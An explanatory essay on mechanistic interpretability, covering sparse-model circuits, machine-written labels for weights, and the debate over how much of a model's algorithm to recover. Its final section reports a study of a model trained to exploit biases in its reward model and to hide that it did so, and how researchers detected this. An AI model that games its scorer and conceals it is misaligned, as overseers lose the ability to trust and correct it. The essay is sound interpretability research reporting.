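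A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others, so the network has less opportunity for superposition. To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

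One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The researchers could draw the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is about to end, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark. Every step can be described plainly, and the circuit has no error nodes.

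Another circuit decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Additional tokens can dilute the average, so the model may close too few brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.07 and two brackets are open. After 20 tokens, the average would be 2/20 = 0.10, and the model would correctly close both. After 40 tokens, it would be 2/40 = 0.05, and the model would close only one.

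The researchers tested longer lists, and the model did fail on them. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had mapped, also failed. This is one of the clearest cases in which knowing a language model's algorithm let people predict a failure.

These explanations cover only the tasks studied. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other connections presumably matter for other text, and some of the components also respond to things outside the task. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day working out each one by hand.

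If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and performs better, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe these sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

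They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. The sparse model would then serve as a readable substitute, much like Anthropic's replacement model. They call these results preliminary, and using a substitute again raises the question of whether the two models work in the same way.

### Labels written by machines

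Even a small sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, and the replacement model for Claude has 30 million features. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 250 working years to label those features. Researchers therefore use other language models to write the labels.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests such labels for single weights. A program switches off a weight, finds the places in a text where this changes the predictions most, and has a language model describe what those places have in common. The description comes with a short piece of code, so a computer can check whether it applies to any word. The program tries 100 descriptions and keeps the best.

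A good description should cover the places where the weight matters and no others. Suppose that switching off a weight everywhere raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.002, which undoes 80% of the increase. Restoring it only where the description does *not* apply lowers the loss to 2.009, which undoes 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so this description scores 80% and passes the 75% threshold. A description that always applied would get a perfect score, so the researchers reject any that covers more than half of the text.

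| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten further texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of that second model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the nonzero weights sampled, not of the descriptions that were correct. They show that sparse training helps, and that a less demanding test can make a model look far more interpretable. In the last model, 12% of the weights seemed to have a good description, but hardly any of those descriptions passed a stricter test. Even in the best model, 85% of the sampled weights failed the strictest test. The weights with the largest effects did better, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models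 passed.

The study covers weights, so its figures do not apply to the features of a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with automatic labels for those features but generally found human ones more reliable. Human labels were not very reliable either. Before the researchers plotted the features for all 10,000 sums, they had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5, because the texts that activated it were usually followed by a 5. They could correct this mistake because arithmetic has exact answers, so the same check is not possible for a feature related to refusing a request.

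If machines write the labels, machines may also have to check them. Whether people then understand the model depends on which part of the work is too much for them. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method, a computer runs a model on a great deal of text to check one description of a weight, but the description is a single line. People who trust the check can use that line to predict when the weight will matter. Here they lose only the ability to verify the label themselves, as when they rely on a calculator.

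Thirty million accurate labels, with all the connections between them, would be too long an explanation for anyone to read. They might let a machine predict the model's behaviour without giving any person that ability. People could ask the machine what a certain change would do, and its answers might be excellent, but they could already get such answers by running the original model. To understand more than before, people would need the machine to find patterns general enough for them to apply to new cases without asking again. The descriptions of single weights also fall short of this, because they cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the calculation.

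### How much of the algorithm to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to recover whole algorithms. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people should not remain ignorant of how powerful AI systems work. He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's problems, and wanted interpretability to detect most of them reliably by 2027. He worried that models might become extremely capable before interpretability could do this.

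A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. They argued that years of effort had produced little of practical use because researchers had wrongly assumed that a large model's behaviour could be explained neatly in terms of small parts, even though such models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain. They recommended starting with patterns across a whole network that correspond to high-level concepts, and going into detail only where necessary.

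Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism, since a mechanistic explanation need not treat the lowest level as the most important. This answers the complaint that mechanistic work must begin with neurons or weights, but leaves a more serious doubt about whether most of what a model does can be described at any level in a way people can use. Lindsey and colleagues report massive complexity behind even simple responses. But circuits for quotation marks and brackets show that some behaviours have short descriptions, at least in small models trained for the purpose. Nobody knows how closely the behaviours people most want to understand resemble these.

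In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had lowered the priority of further work on sparse autoencoders, partly because in its own tests they had done worse than simpler probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of request. In December the team, led by Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked out how a small network adds, called for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers pick a concrete problem, use the simplest method that might solve it, and measure whether it works. Barez and colleagues now treat pragmatic and "ambitious" interpretability as two of six orientations in the field.

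The positions are closer than the titles suggest. Amodei hoped for a kind of diagnosis, and the pragmatic approach also aims at that. A scan that detects most problems would not require a complete account of the algorithm, any more than a doctor needs one of the brain. The positions differ more over method. Detailed study may reveal mechanisms that nobody would have thought to test for, such as the separate estimate in Claude's addition, and a team that works only on chosen problems may miss them. But a team that studies whatever mechanisms it can find may end up with the ones that are easiest to describe rather than the ones that matter most.

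Lindsey and colleagues tried this kind of diagnosis on a model that others at Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. They found a feature for those biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the conversational format. One bias favoured poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the feature and several related ones lowered the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

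The researchers could do this without knowing most of the model's algorithm. But they already knew about the hidden goal when they looked for it. They warn that their method would quite possibly miss a dangerous mechanism in another model, and that finding nothing would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.
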